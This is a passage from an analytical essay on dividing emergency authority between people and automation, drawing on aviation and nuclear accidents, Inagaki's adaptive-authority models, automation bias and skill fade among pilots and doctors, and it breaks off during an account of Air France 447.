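People can also stop the right response after automation has started it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps automatically began to replace it. A control room indicator seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and thought the circuit was too full. They had been trained to prevent this, so they cut back the pumps. The reactor was still losing water, and about half of its core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

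In the terms of the previous section, this was a case of *w*, in which people wreck a correct automatic response by overriding it. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, so the operators had time to think, but they started from a mistaken picture of the reactor and kept to it. The accident therefore extends the argument for automatic action to some slow emergencies. Billings's supporters can reply that the people who were supposed to be in command had misleading instruments.

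In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heeded a ground proximity warning but still hit a mountain. Flying at night and behind schedule, they had accepted a more direct approach, which left them too high. To descend faster, they extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag. After a wrong entry in the flight computer, they lost track of their position and flew into a mountainous area. When the "pull up" warning sounded, the pilot immediately pulled back and applied maximum thrust, but left the speed brakes out.

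Inagaki argues that the crew would have escaped if the aircraft had retracted the speed brakes automatically when the pilot applied full thrust. He finds it almost impossible to imagine why anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. The automation would only be carrying out the pilot's latest intention, so it would not need to recognise the emergency. The pilot at Cali reacted immediately but did only part of what was needed, so *h* has to mean more than a prompt reaction.

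However, working out what a pilot intends can go badly wrong. Inagaki also describes an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to continue the landing without properly cancelling it. The autopilot was still carrying out that instruction, so it kept pitching the aircraft up while the pilot pushed the nose down, until the aircraft stalled.

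### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the main evidence against automatic action. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing's remedy included MCAS, software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, from September 2019, MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was too large. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they used the switches.

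Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew reversed it, and MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered each push until the last few, which they countered only in part. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

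On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same false reading. After several automatic movements, they noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and cut off its electrical power. The captain restored the power, the problem returned almost immediately, and he cut it off again. They adjusted the stabiliser manually for the rest of the flight. So a crew could stop MCAS without knowing what it was, but their success made the danger easy to miss. The captain reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light to an engineer, and the next crew met the same fault.

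On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to reverse it with the electric switches about three seconds after it ended. After the crew cut the stabiliser's power, they had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before the crash they used the switches again, with the power apparently restored, and five seconds later MCAS made its last movement. All 157 people aboard died.

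Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it immediately and follow a procedure they knew from memory. To check this, it moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator and watched how pilots responded. But it did not simulate a failed sensor. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, that failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights, and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

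The assumption about speed was especially optimistic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the MAX for the US Congress. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and called the condition "catastrophic". That November, a Boeing employee wrote in an internal email that "The reaction time was long" (Fortune, 2020). Boeing included the result in six internal reports over several years but never told the FAA or the airlines, according to CBS News.

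The case for automatic action is that people react slowly, but MCAS was certified on the assumption that pilots would react quickly. A designer who relies on people to catch false activations is relying on the ability that automation was supposed to replace, at a moment when the automation has added to the emergency.

Inagaki and Sheridan's model assumes that the computer's checks fail independently and that a false activation is a single event. In the MAX crashes, however, one faulty sensor kept giving a false reading, so MCAS activated again after each correction. The same sensor also set off alerts that made the problem harder to diagnose. Crews were therefore less likely to recover from a false activation than tests of the activation alone could show.

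### The reply that MCAS was bad automation

A supporter of automatic action can accept all of this as an argument against MCAS, but not against automation in general. MCAS could act on a single sensor when a second one was available, and nothing stopped it from repeating a movement that the pilots had just reversed. Boeing later developed a software update with additional layers of protection. Auto GCAS, by contrast, briefly takes control to recover the aircraft when a collision is imminent, and it has a strong record.

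The reply is correct but incomplete, because anyone deciding whether to let a new system act alone has to know beforehand whether it is more like Auto GCAS or more like MCAS. On paper, pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's movement at any time, which people often take as a sign of good automation. If supporters call a system good when it works and bad after it has crashed an aircraft, no accident can count against their view. Defenders of human authority face the same objection.

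Some of the faults in MCAS were visible beforehand. Engineers could have seen from the design that a single sensor could activate it, and Boeing had the result of the 2012 test. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the company changed neither the design nor the training in response. This supports the reply, because a more careful company might have avoided the crashes. The support is weaker if the people who decide whether to trust a system have to rely on what its maker tells them.

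The official checks did not expose the problem either. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both judged the certification compliant. "It was compliant and people died," he said, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The NTSB found that Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and that these were consistent with federal rules and guidance. It was concerned that other manufacturers might have relied on similar assumptions.

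Better checks are possible. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought more rigorous methods probably existed, but regulators did not require them for systems like MCAS. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off. Such tests might well have exposed the danger in MCAS, but they would be less likely to find a flaw as rare as the one on Qantas Flight 72.

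Billings's demand for conclusive proof would have kept MCAS, as Boeing first built it, out of the 737 MAX. It would probably also have kept Auto GCAS out of the F-16, because no test programme can prove that a system will never pull up at the wrong moment. Most of the 13 pilots Auto GCAS is credited with saving would then probably have died.

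## The case for shifting authority with the situation

A single emergency can favour the pilot at first and the computer a few seconds later. Arguing for either people or automation means deciding in advance who has final authority in a given kind of emergency. Situation-adaptive authority instead shifts it between them as the advantage shifts. Inagaki counts Auto GCAS as an example, because a pilot who pulls up in time keeps control and the computer takes over only if the pilot does not.

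The idea grew out of a 1974 University of Illinois project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, sponsored by the US Air Force. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the investigators found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions. William Rouse, who developed the idea, later added an argument about who should start the transfer. People need help most when they are busiest, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for arranging it. Rouse reasoned that anyone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one, so the automation may have to start the transfer itself.

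### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki's main example is an engine that fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilot must either stop or take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed, and must continue the take-off once it has reached V1. This speed varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

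The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles. Inagaki wrote in the original 2000 paper that there were reports every year of aircraft overrunning the runway after pilots had wrongly rejected a take-off.

Inagaki's model rests on three assumptions:

- A sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure, but the alert can be false.
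- The pilot may misread the situation. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the pilot may hesitate, unable to say whether the alert is right or wrong.
- Wrong decisions and late decisions both have costs, which depend on the situation.

Inagaki then calculated the expected loss after an alert, which is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft's speed is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

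The result follows from the rising cost of delay, which a much simpler model with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are false. The computer acts on all 100, so it makes 10 mistakes. The pilot sees through half of the false alerts and makes only five mistakes, but hesitates over 20 of the 100. If a mistake costs 1 unit and a hesitation costs *c*, then:

computer's loss = 10

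pilot's loss = 5 + 20 × *c*

The pilot is the better choice as long as *c* is less than 0.25. Far below V1, plenty of runway remains and a second's hesitation does almost no harm, so the pilot's better judgement outweighs the delay. Near V1, the same second can carry the aircraft past the speed from which it can still stop, and *c* rises above 0.25. This happens sooner on a short runway than on a long one, so the speed at which authority should pass to the automation depends on the runway.

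In this simple model, a pilot who never hesitated would be the better choice at every speed. The case for the computer near V1 therefore requires only a real chance that the pilot will hesitate, even if the computer's judgement is no better than the pilot's. Nobody can tell before a particular take-off whether the pilot will hesitate.

Defenders of human authority can propose a better display instead. The usual alert reads "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it while the aircraft accelerates. Inagaki concluded that pilots could keep authority throughout the take-off only if the display supported the decision directly, with a message such as "Go" or "Abort". *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which such messages worked better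 than a conventional alert. But the same researchers also found that decisions were more accurate when authority could pass to the computer than with a better display alone. And a pilot who obeys an "Abort" message within a second, with no time to check it, has kept authority mainly in name.

Airliners already use a mild version of this idea. If sensors detect an engine fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. The designers judged that once a crew can no longer stop safely, it is better for them to hear the bell later. The pilots keep their authority, but the system delays a warning that could affect how they use it.

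Take-off suits Inagaki's argument unusually well because the crew can judge how much time remains from a single number, the aircraft's speed, and everyone agrees beforehand on the right action below and above V1. The King Air flight over Colorado had no equivalent of V1, and no instrument could show the crew when Autoland became able to fly the aircraft better than they could.

### Weighing missed emergencies against false activations

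A more general test comes from Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. They used expected value to decide whether a person or an automatic system should be responsible for detecting a failure. If *p* is the probability of an emergency on a given occasion, the expected cost of putting either party in charge is:

*p* × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false activation) × (false activation rate)

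Here each cost is how much worse the outcome is than a correct decision would have been. Automation is preferable when its total is lower than the person's, which is the case when:

*p* × (cost of a miss) × (human miss rate − automation miss rate) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false activation) × (automation false rate − human false rate)

Automation catches emergencies that people would miss, but it also acts more often when nothing is wrong.

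Imagine an emergency that arises once in 100,000 occasions, so that *p* is 0.00001. People miss 30 per cent of these emergencies and the automation misses 2 per cent. On safe occasions, people act falsely once in a million times and the automation once in 10,000. A miss costs 1,000 units. All these figures are invented. Over ten million occasions, about 100 of them emergencies, they produce the following results:

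| | Person in charge | Automation in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 30 | 2 |
| False activations | 10 | 1,000 |

Automation prevents 28 misses, worth 28,000 units, and adds 990 false activations. It is therefore the better choice as long as a false activation counts for less than about 28 units (28,000 divided by 990), which means a missed emergency must be at least 35 times as bad as a false activation. That would easily be true if the false activation were an unnecessary warning, but it might not be if it were an unnecessary dive by an airliner full of passengers.

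Suppose engineers count each false activation as a loss of 10 units. The extra false activations then add up to a loss of 9,900 units against a gain of 28,000, so automation is clearly the better choice. But if the automation's false-activation rate is really one in 1,000, ten times the engineers' estimate, the loss is 99,900 units and the person should be in charge. Even an underestimate of slightly less than threefold would reverse the answer. Such rates are hard to establish before a system has been used in many emergencies, so a margin that looks generous may be too small.

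The criterion's inputs can change during an emergency, so its answer can change too. On a quiet day with good visibility, the same crew might miss only 3 per cent of emergencies instead of 30. Automation would then prevent only one miss per ten million occasions instead of 28, and would be worth having only if a false activation cost about 1 unit or less. At a cost of 10, authority should stay with the crew on the quiet day and pass to the automation when they are overloaded. The criterion therefore supports shifting authority if someone can tell an overloaded crew from a rested one.

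It also leaves out speed, because it counts only whether a response is right. Inagaki's take-off model adds a penalty for late responses. Engineers could roughly account for speed by counting any response that comes too late as a miss, which raises the human miss rate when there is less time to respond.

Sheridan and Parasuraman acknowledge that expected value is not the only possible standard. A different standard can favour a different division of authority. Inagaki describes a computer simulation he carried out with Furukawa and Niwa of a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power station. They compared three ways of automating one step in the emergency procedure, shutting off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. The automation could wait for the operator's approval, act unless the operator vetoed it, or act first and inform the operator afterwards. Acting unless vetoed gave the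 shortest expected time to complete the task, while acting first put the least mental load on the operator. A designer choosing between these two would have to decide whether the time or the operator's spare attention mattered more.

### False alarms when emergencies are rare

In the worked example, the automation activates about 1,098 times in ten million occasions, and about 9 per cent of those activations (98) respond to a real emergency. It correctly does nothing on 99.99 per cent of safe occasions, but safe occasions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, as they do with automatic braking, so most of its activations are false alarms. The person acts 80 times, 70 of them in real emergencies.

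Greater rarity makes this worse. If the emergency were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, fewer than 1 per cent of the automation's alarms would be real, and the highest acceptable cost of a false activation would fall from about 28 units to less than 3. Rarity therefore gives false activations more weight in the comparison, and here it favours whichever party triggers them less often. People often treat rarity as a reason to automate the response, since nobody gets to practise it. That is a fair point about the human miss rate, but it leaves out false activations.

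For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the automation's false-alarm rate would have to fall about tenfold, to roughly one in 100,000. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes how hard that is in real warning systems, where hazards are so rare that designing for few misses leads to more false alarms. Better sensors reduce the problem but don't remove it. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) noted in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that cars could already have cheap, reliable radar, but that practical constraints still made perfect detection difficult.

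A system whose alarms are 91 per cent false can still be worth having. If it acts by itself and its false activations do little harm, the criterion already accounts for that harm as acceptable. The proportion of false alarms matters more if the system only warns, because people who hear ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all. It also matters if the alarm transfers authority, because most transfers would then take control from someone who was doing nothing wrong.

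### Who decides when authority passes

Inagaki describes three ways to trigger a transfer of authority. The system can detect a defined event, such as an engine failure. It can measure the operator's performance or physical state, for instance by heart rate or pupil size. Or it can use a model of human performance to predict when the operator will be overloaded.

Each way of triggering a transfer of authority has a weakness that matters in emergencies. Measurements may show that an operator is struggling only after help was needed, and sensors can react to brief, meaningless fluctuations. Good models of human performance are hard to build, and people differ. Defined events are the easiest trigger to use, but someone has to define them beforehand. Billings's argument that designers cannot foresee every event therefore applies to the trigger as well as to the response. An emergency that no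 designer imagined may never set off the transfer, or may set off the wrong one.

Automation can intervene because it has misjudged the situation, as in some of the earlier cases. On Qantas Flight 72, the trigger was a false angle-of-attack reading, and on the King Air it was apparently a lack of response from a crew that was awake. Sheridan and Nadler give the example of software that has not detected that an aircraft has landed and so overrides the pilot's attempts to brake.

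If all mistakes are equally harmful, a judge improves safety only if it chooses correctly more often than a fixed rule would. Suppose that the pilot would do better in 80 of every 100 emergencies and the computer in the other 20. Always leaving the pilot in charge puts the better party in charge in 80 cases. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time raises this to 90, but one that is right 75 per cent of the time lowers it to 75, which is less safe than having no judge. The judge has to be even more accurate when one party is nearly always better. If the computer were better in only two of every 100 emergencies, the judge would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time to improve on always leaving the pilot in charge.

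Giving the decision to the person avoids some of these errors but brings back Rouse's problem of the overloaded operator. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In an experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided whether to automate a tracking task. In other experiments, leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial when their workload changed abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. Of these conditions, an abrupt change in workload is the closest to an emergency, so that result gives some support to letting the computer start the transfer. But the participants in these laboratory tasks were not in danger.

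If the computer can start the transfer of authority, a hardware fault, a software error or bad data may trigger it. Inagaki points out that operators may then have to watch the computer constantly, on top of their other work. This partly defeats the purpose of a system meant to relieve overloaded people.

A person can also choose the arrangement before the emergency begins. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against attack, has a manual mode, a mode in which the system prepares the weapon but a person has to press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave the crew too little time to respond. Choosing the mode in advance leaves the judgement to a person and gives them more time to make it. However, whoever selects the automatic mode has to guess what kind of attack will come, and if a friendly aircraft approaches in the meantime, the system is already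 set to fire without human approval.

### When both parties fly the aircraft

Even a well-timed transfer of authority can fail if one party does not know about it or does not accept it. In the Nagoya crash of 1994, the pilot knew that the autopilot was still set to abandon the landing. Inagaki describes a contest between two controllers with opposite goals, in which the autopilot used the stabiliser and the pilot used the elevator, a hinged surface attached to the stabiliser. The software treated the pilot's input as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and countered it more strongly, so the pilot pushed harder.

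Either landing or climbing away would probably have been safe, but the aircraft crashed because the crew and the automation were each attempting a different one. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion cannot capture this kind of failure, since it compares a person in charge with automation in charge and doesn't cover flights on which both are. Every system that shifts authority creates more opportunities for this failure than one that never does.

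The human and the automated system can also be working towards different goals without the human noticing. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute, a much steeper descent. The pilots did not notice until the last moment, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

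With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, the danger is that neither the driver nor the system brakes. Inagaki imagines another car cutting into the gap. The driver assumes the system has detected it and will brake, but the system is still following the original car further ahead. The driver has the authority and ability to brake but leaves it to the system.

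A person can also be wrong to overrule automation that is coordinating with somebody else. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany, although both carried a system designed to prevent mid-air collisions. The two units had coordinated their advice, which was for one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but the second followed air traffic control instead and descended too. Each crew had final authority over its own aircraft, but the coordinated advice worked only if both crews followed it.

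Clearer communication would prevent some of these failures. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray proposed an extra level of automation for emergencies, at which the computer announces an action and immediately carries it out. It falls between levels 5 and 6 on the eight-step scale because the person gets notice but no veto. An announcement might stop a pilot from resisting a manoeuvre that would otherwise be confusing. If the operator also tells the computer about planned actions, both have more precise information about each other, but the operator has more work to do.

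If the trigger for transferring control is too sensitive, small changes in conditions can pass control back and forth between the person and the system. Scallen, Hancock and Duley, whose experiment Inagaki summarises, switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Designers can make the system wait before returning control, but then it may keep control after the person has recovered.

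Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied trust in automation that can take over a decision when time is short, and noted that people might not accept it even where safety required it. Participants trusted the automation more when it was more reliable. That is sensible, but in a rare emergency people have few chances to learn how reliable it is.

### Person and machine as one system

Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Donald Norman, who study how people work with technology, object to asking whether a person or a machine is better, because in their view the two succeed or fail as one system. Norman blamed many accidents on automation that gave its operators too little feedback, and thought that improving feedback would do more good than reducing automation. Sheridan and Nadler similarly say that automating a task keeps people involved as supervisors, who have to plan the work, program the computer, monitor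 it and step in when it fails.

The objection undermines the criterion's arithmetic because the human miss rate, which the criterion treats as a fact about people, depends partly on the automation they work with. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then checks the evidence and decides what to do. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to best balance detections and false alarms for the monitor alone, but Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the monitor and the person together. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that they also showed the combination may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are relatively infrequent.

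Extending the earlier example shows why this matters. Suppose a false activation causes a loss of 20 units, so that automation is a better choice than the person under the criterion. Suppose also that the automation only raises the alarm, and the person checks each alarm before deciding whether to act. The person accepts 90 per cent of real alarms and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false ones. These percentages are also invented.

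| Arrangement | Missed emergencies | False activations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 30 | 10 | 30,200 |
| Automation alone | 2 | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| Automation warns, person checks | 12 | 50 | 13,000 |

The combination leads to much smaller losses than either party alone, which someone comparing only the first two rows would overlook. But it works only if the person takes the alarms seriously. If the many false alarms led the person to dismiss half of the real ones and to notice nothing without an alarm, the pair would miss 51 emergencies, compared with the 30 the person would miss alone.

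Inagaki accepts much of this. He and Sheridan cite Hollnagel and Woods's description of people and machines as "equal" partners, and they want either to be able to start a transfer of authority. The joint view is also the more useful guide for almost everything that happens before an emergency, including designing displays, setting thresholds and training crews.

It does not say whether the pilot or the computer should control the brakes when an aircraft is two seconds from V1, the computer is set to stop and the pilot is pushing the throttles forward. Equal partners cannot compromise at that point, because a half-completed stop or takeoff would be worse than committing to either. Nagoya was a failure of the joint system, as Hollnagel, Woods and Norman would expect, but it was also a failure to settle which of two incompatible commands would prevail. The combination in the last row of the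 table is the best of the three only when there is time to check an alarm. Otherwise, the choice is again between the first two rows.

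## Are people still ready when automation hands over?

How often a crew fails in an emergency depends partly on how much of its routine work has been automated. A pilot who flies several approaches by hand every week will probably cope better with a failed autopilot than one who has spent ten years watching the autopilot fly them. Automation may therefore be weakening the skills that people with final authority need to overrule it.

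### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants and cockpits. Its steps are:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, which mostly means watching the automation and taking over if it fails.
2. People who only watch stop practising, so their manual skill and their knowledge of the system fade.
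3. They also lose track of what the system is doing at the moment.
4. Automation usually hands over when something has already gone wrong and the system needs unusual handling.
5. So people have to take over when the task demands more skill than usual, and they have less skill than they used to.

Bainbridge gave an example of the second step. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and sends it swinging around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may also overcorrect. The operator then struggles to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy control, and correcting them adds to the workload.

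On the third step, she noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation in seconds has no time to do this. Researchers now use "out of the loop" to describe someone who has been monitoring automation and has lost track of what it is doing.

Telling people to pay attention does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

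People's reliability in emergencies can change with how much practice they get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation hands over 100 emergencies in a million flights and practised crews prevent an accident in 90 of them. Engineers then improve the automation so that it hands over only 20. If crews still succeeded 90 per cent of the time, accidents would fall from ten to two. If crews with less practice succeed only 60 per cent of the time, accidents fall to eight, so flying is safer overall even though crews have become much worse at handling emergencies. If they succeed less than half the time, there are more accidents than with the old automation.

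The evidence for human authority is weaker where it depends on skills that today's operators may lack. The crew who steered a DC-10 to Sioux City with engine thrust in 1989 had learned to fly with far less automation than today's pilots. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

### Missing what the automation missed

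Skill fades over months or years, but automation can also affect people's attention within an hour. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, described an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

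Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka's team told them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The averages were as follows:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
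| Missed events among the six it did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, but they missed about 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted each one. Both errors are examples of automation bias, the tendency to rely on what an automatic system reports, or fails to report, despite other evidence.

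By subtraction, the aid produced about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. So it was worth having only if a mistake on those 12 was less than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on the others. If the events an aid mishandles are emergencies, mistakes on them can easily be far more harmful than that.

Excessive faith in the aid does not fully explain the result, because the students on average thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But the participants were students in a short session with nothing at stake, so the percentages do not apply to professionals.

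Professionals can make the same kind of mistake, though. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. The aid helped while it was reliable, but when it failed to flag a particular conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without an aid. Wickens and Kessel had earlier found that people noticed failures better when they controlled a system manually than when they monitored automation. The former NTSB investigator Barry Strauch describes their experiment in *Ironies of Automation*, his 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper.

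EASA's researchers counted the loss of cross-checking among the dangers of flying with one pilot, but having a second crew member made no significant difference to how many unannounced events participants missed when Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Overall, they missed an average of 1.85 of six events. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. A companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

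This suggests that two people watching the same automation are not independent checks. If each has a 40 per cent chance of missing an unannounced failure, both will miss it 16 per cent of the time if their attention fails independently, but close to 40 per cent of the time if they relax for the same reason. A co-pilot can still take over from an incapacitated captain, and real crews train to work together, so this doesn't show that a second pilot is useless.

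### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. A second pilot sat beside each of them and did routine tasks on request, but did not offer advice or point out problems.

Most of the pilots could still fly well by hand, though few practised without any automated guidance. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and shows it on a map, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it.

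The researchers also switched off the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had other working altimeters. In another test, every airspeed reading was false, and 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Eight pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other eight had four to 13.

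Casner and colleagues periodically asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study had 16 pilots and found a correlation, so it is equally possible that some people are worse at both concentrating and diagnosing faults. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, so it cannot show how much these pilots had forgotten and how much they had never been able to do.

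The good news about hand-flying is also disputed. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested a much larger sample, 126 airline pilots, on a manual approach using basic instruments and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. But long-haul pilots, the main concern, use automation heavily and also fly only a few times a month, so it is hard to separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often.

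Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to highlight possible polyps. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

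The decline suggests that skill or attention can fade within months, even among doctors who still work unaided some of the time. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. The size of the decline also can't be applied directly to emergencies, because a colonoscopy is a routine search that doctors perform often, without the pressure of a crisis. But people who have to take over in a rare emergency get even less practice than these doctors did, so if the decline is real, it is a reason to expect at least some loss of skill in emergencies too.

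### Training for an emergency that arrives on schedule

Pilots practise emergencies, usually in simulators and often knowing what is about to happen. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how Casner, Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms. They knew the correct response, but had trouble recognising that the situation required it.

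In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), 20 airline pilots practised recovering from a stall in predictable scenarios, then faced one stall they expected and one they did not. They had significantly more trouble following the recommended recovery steps when the stall surprised them. EASA likewise warns that startled pilots may discard well-learned procedures for "the first thing that comes to mind".

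More recent work separates startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening, from surprise at an event that does not fit expectations. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 pilots through eight simulated flights, with events such as a lightning strike, an engine failure and cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Those who reported more startle answered more slowly, but the researchers found no significant link with surprise. Surprise could still affect the flying itself, which is a different task from sorting numbers.

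Manufacturers often use test pilots to find out how crews will respond, as Boeing did with MCAS. In a small study reported by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2023, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. Woods notes in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* that pilots tend to respond faster in a simulator, so their reactions in real events may be slower still.

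### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with 228 people aboard. The captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

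The aircraft was flying steadily and could have continued to. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known pitch angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. Neither co-pilot called for it. The co-pilot at the controls pulled back on the sidestick, and the aircraft climbed steeply towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. When his colleague noticed the climb and told him to go back down, he lowered the nose, but not enough.

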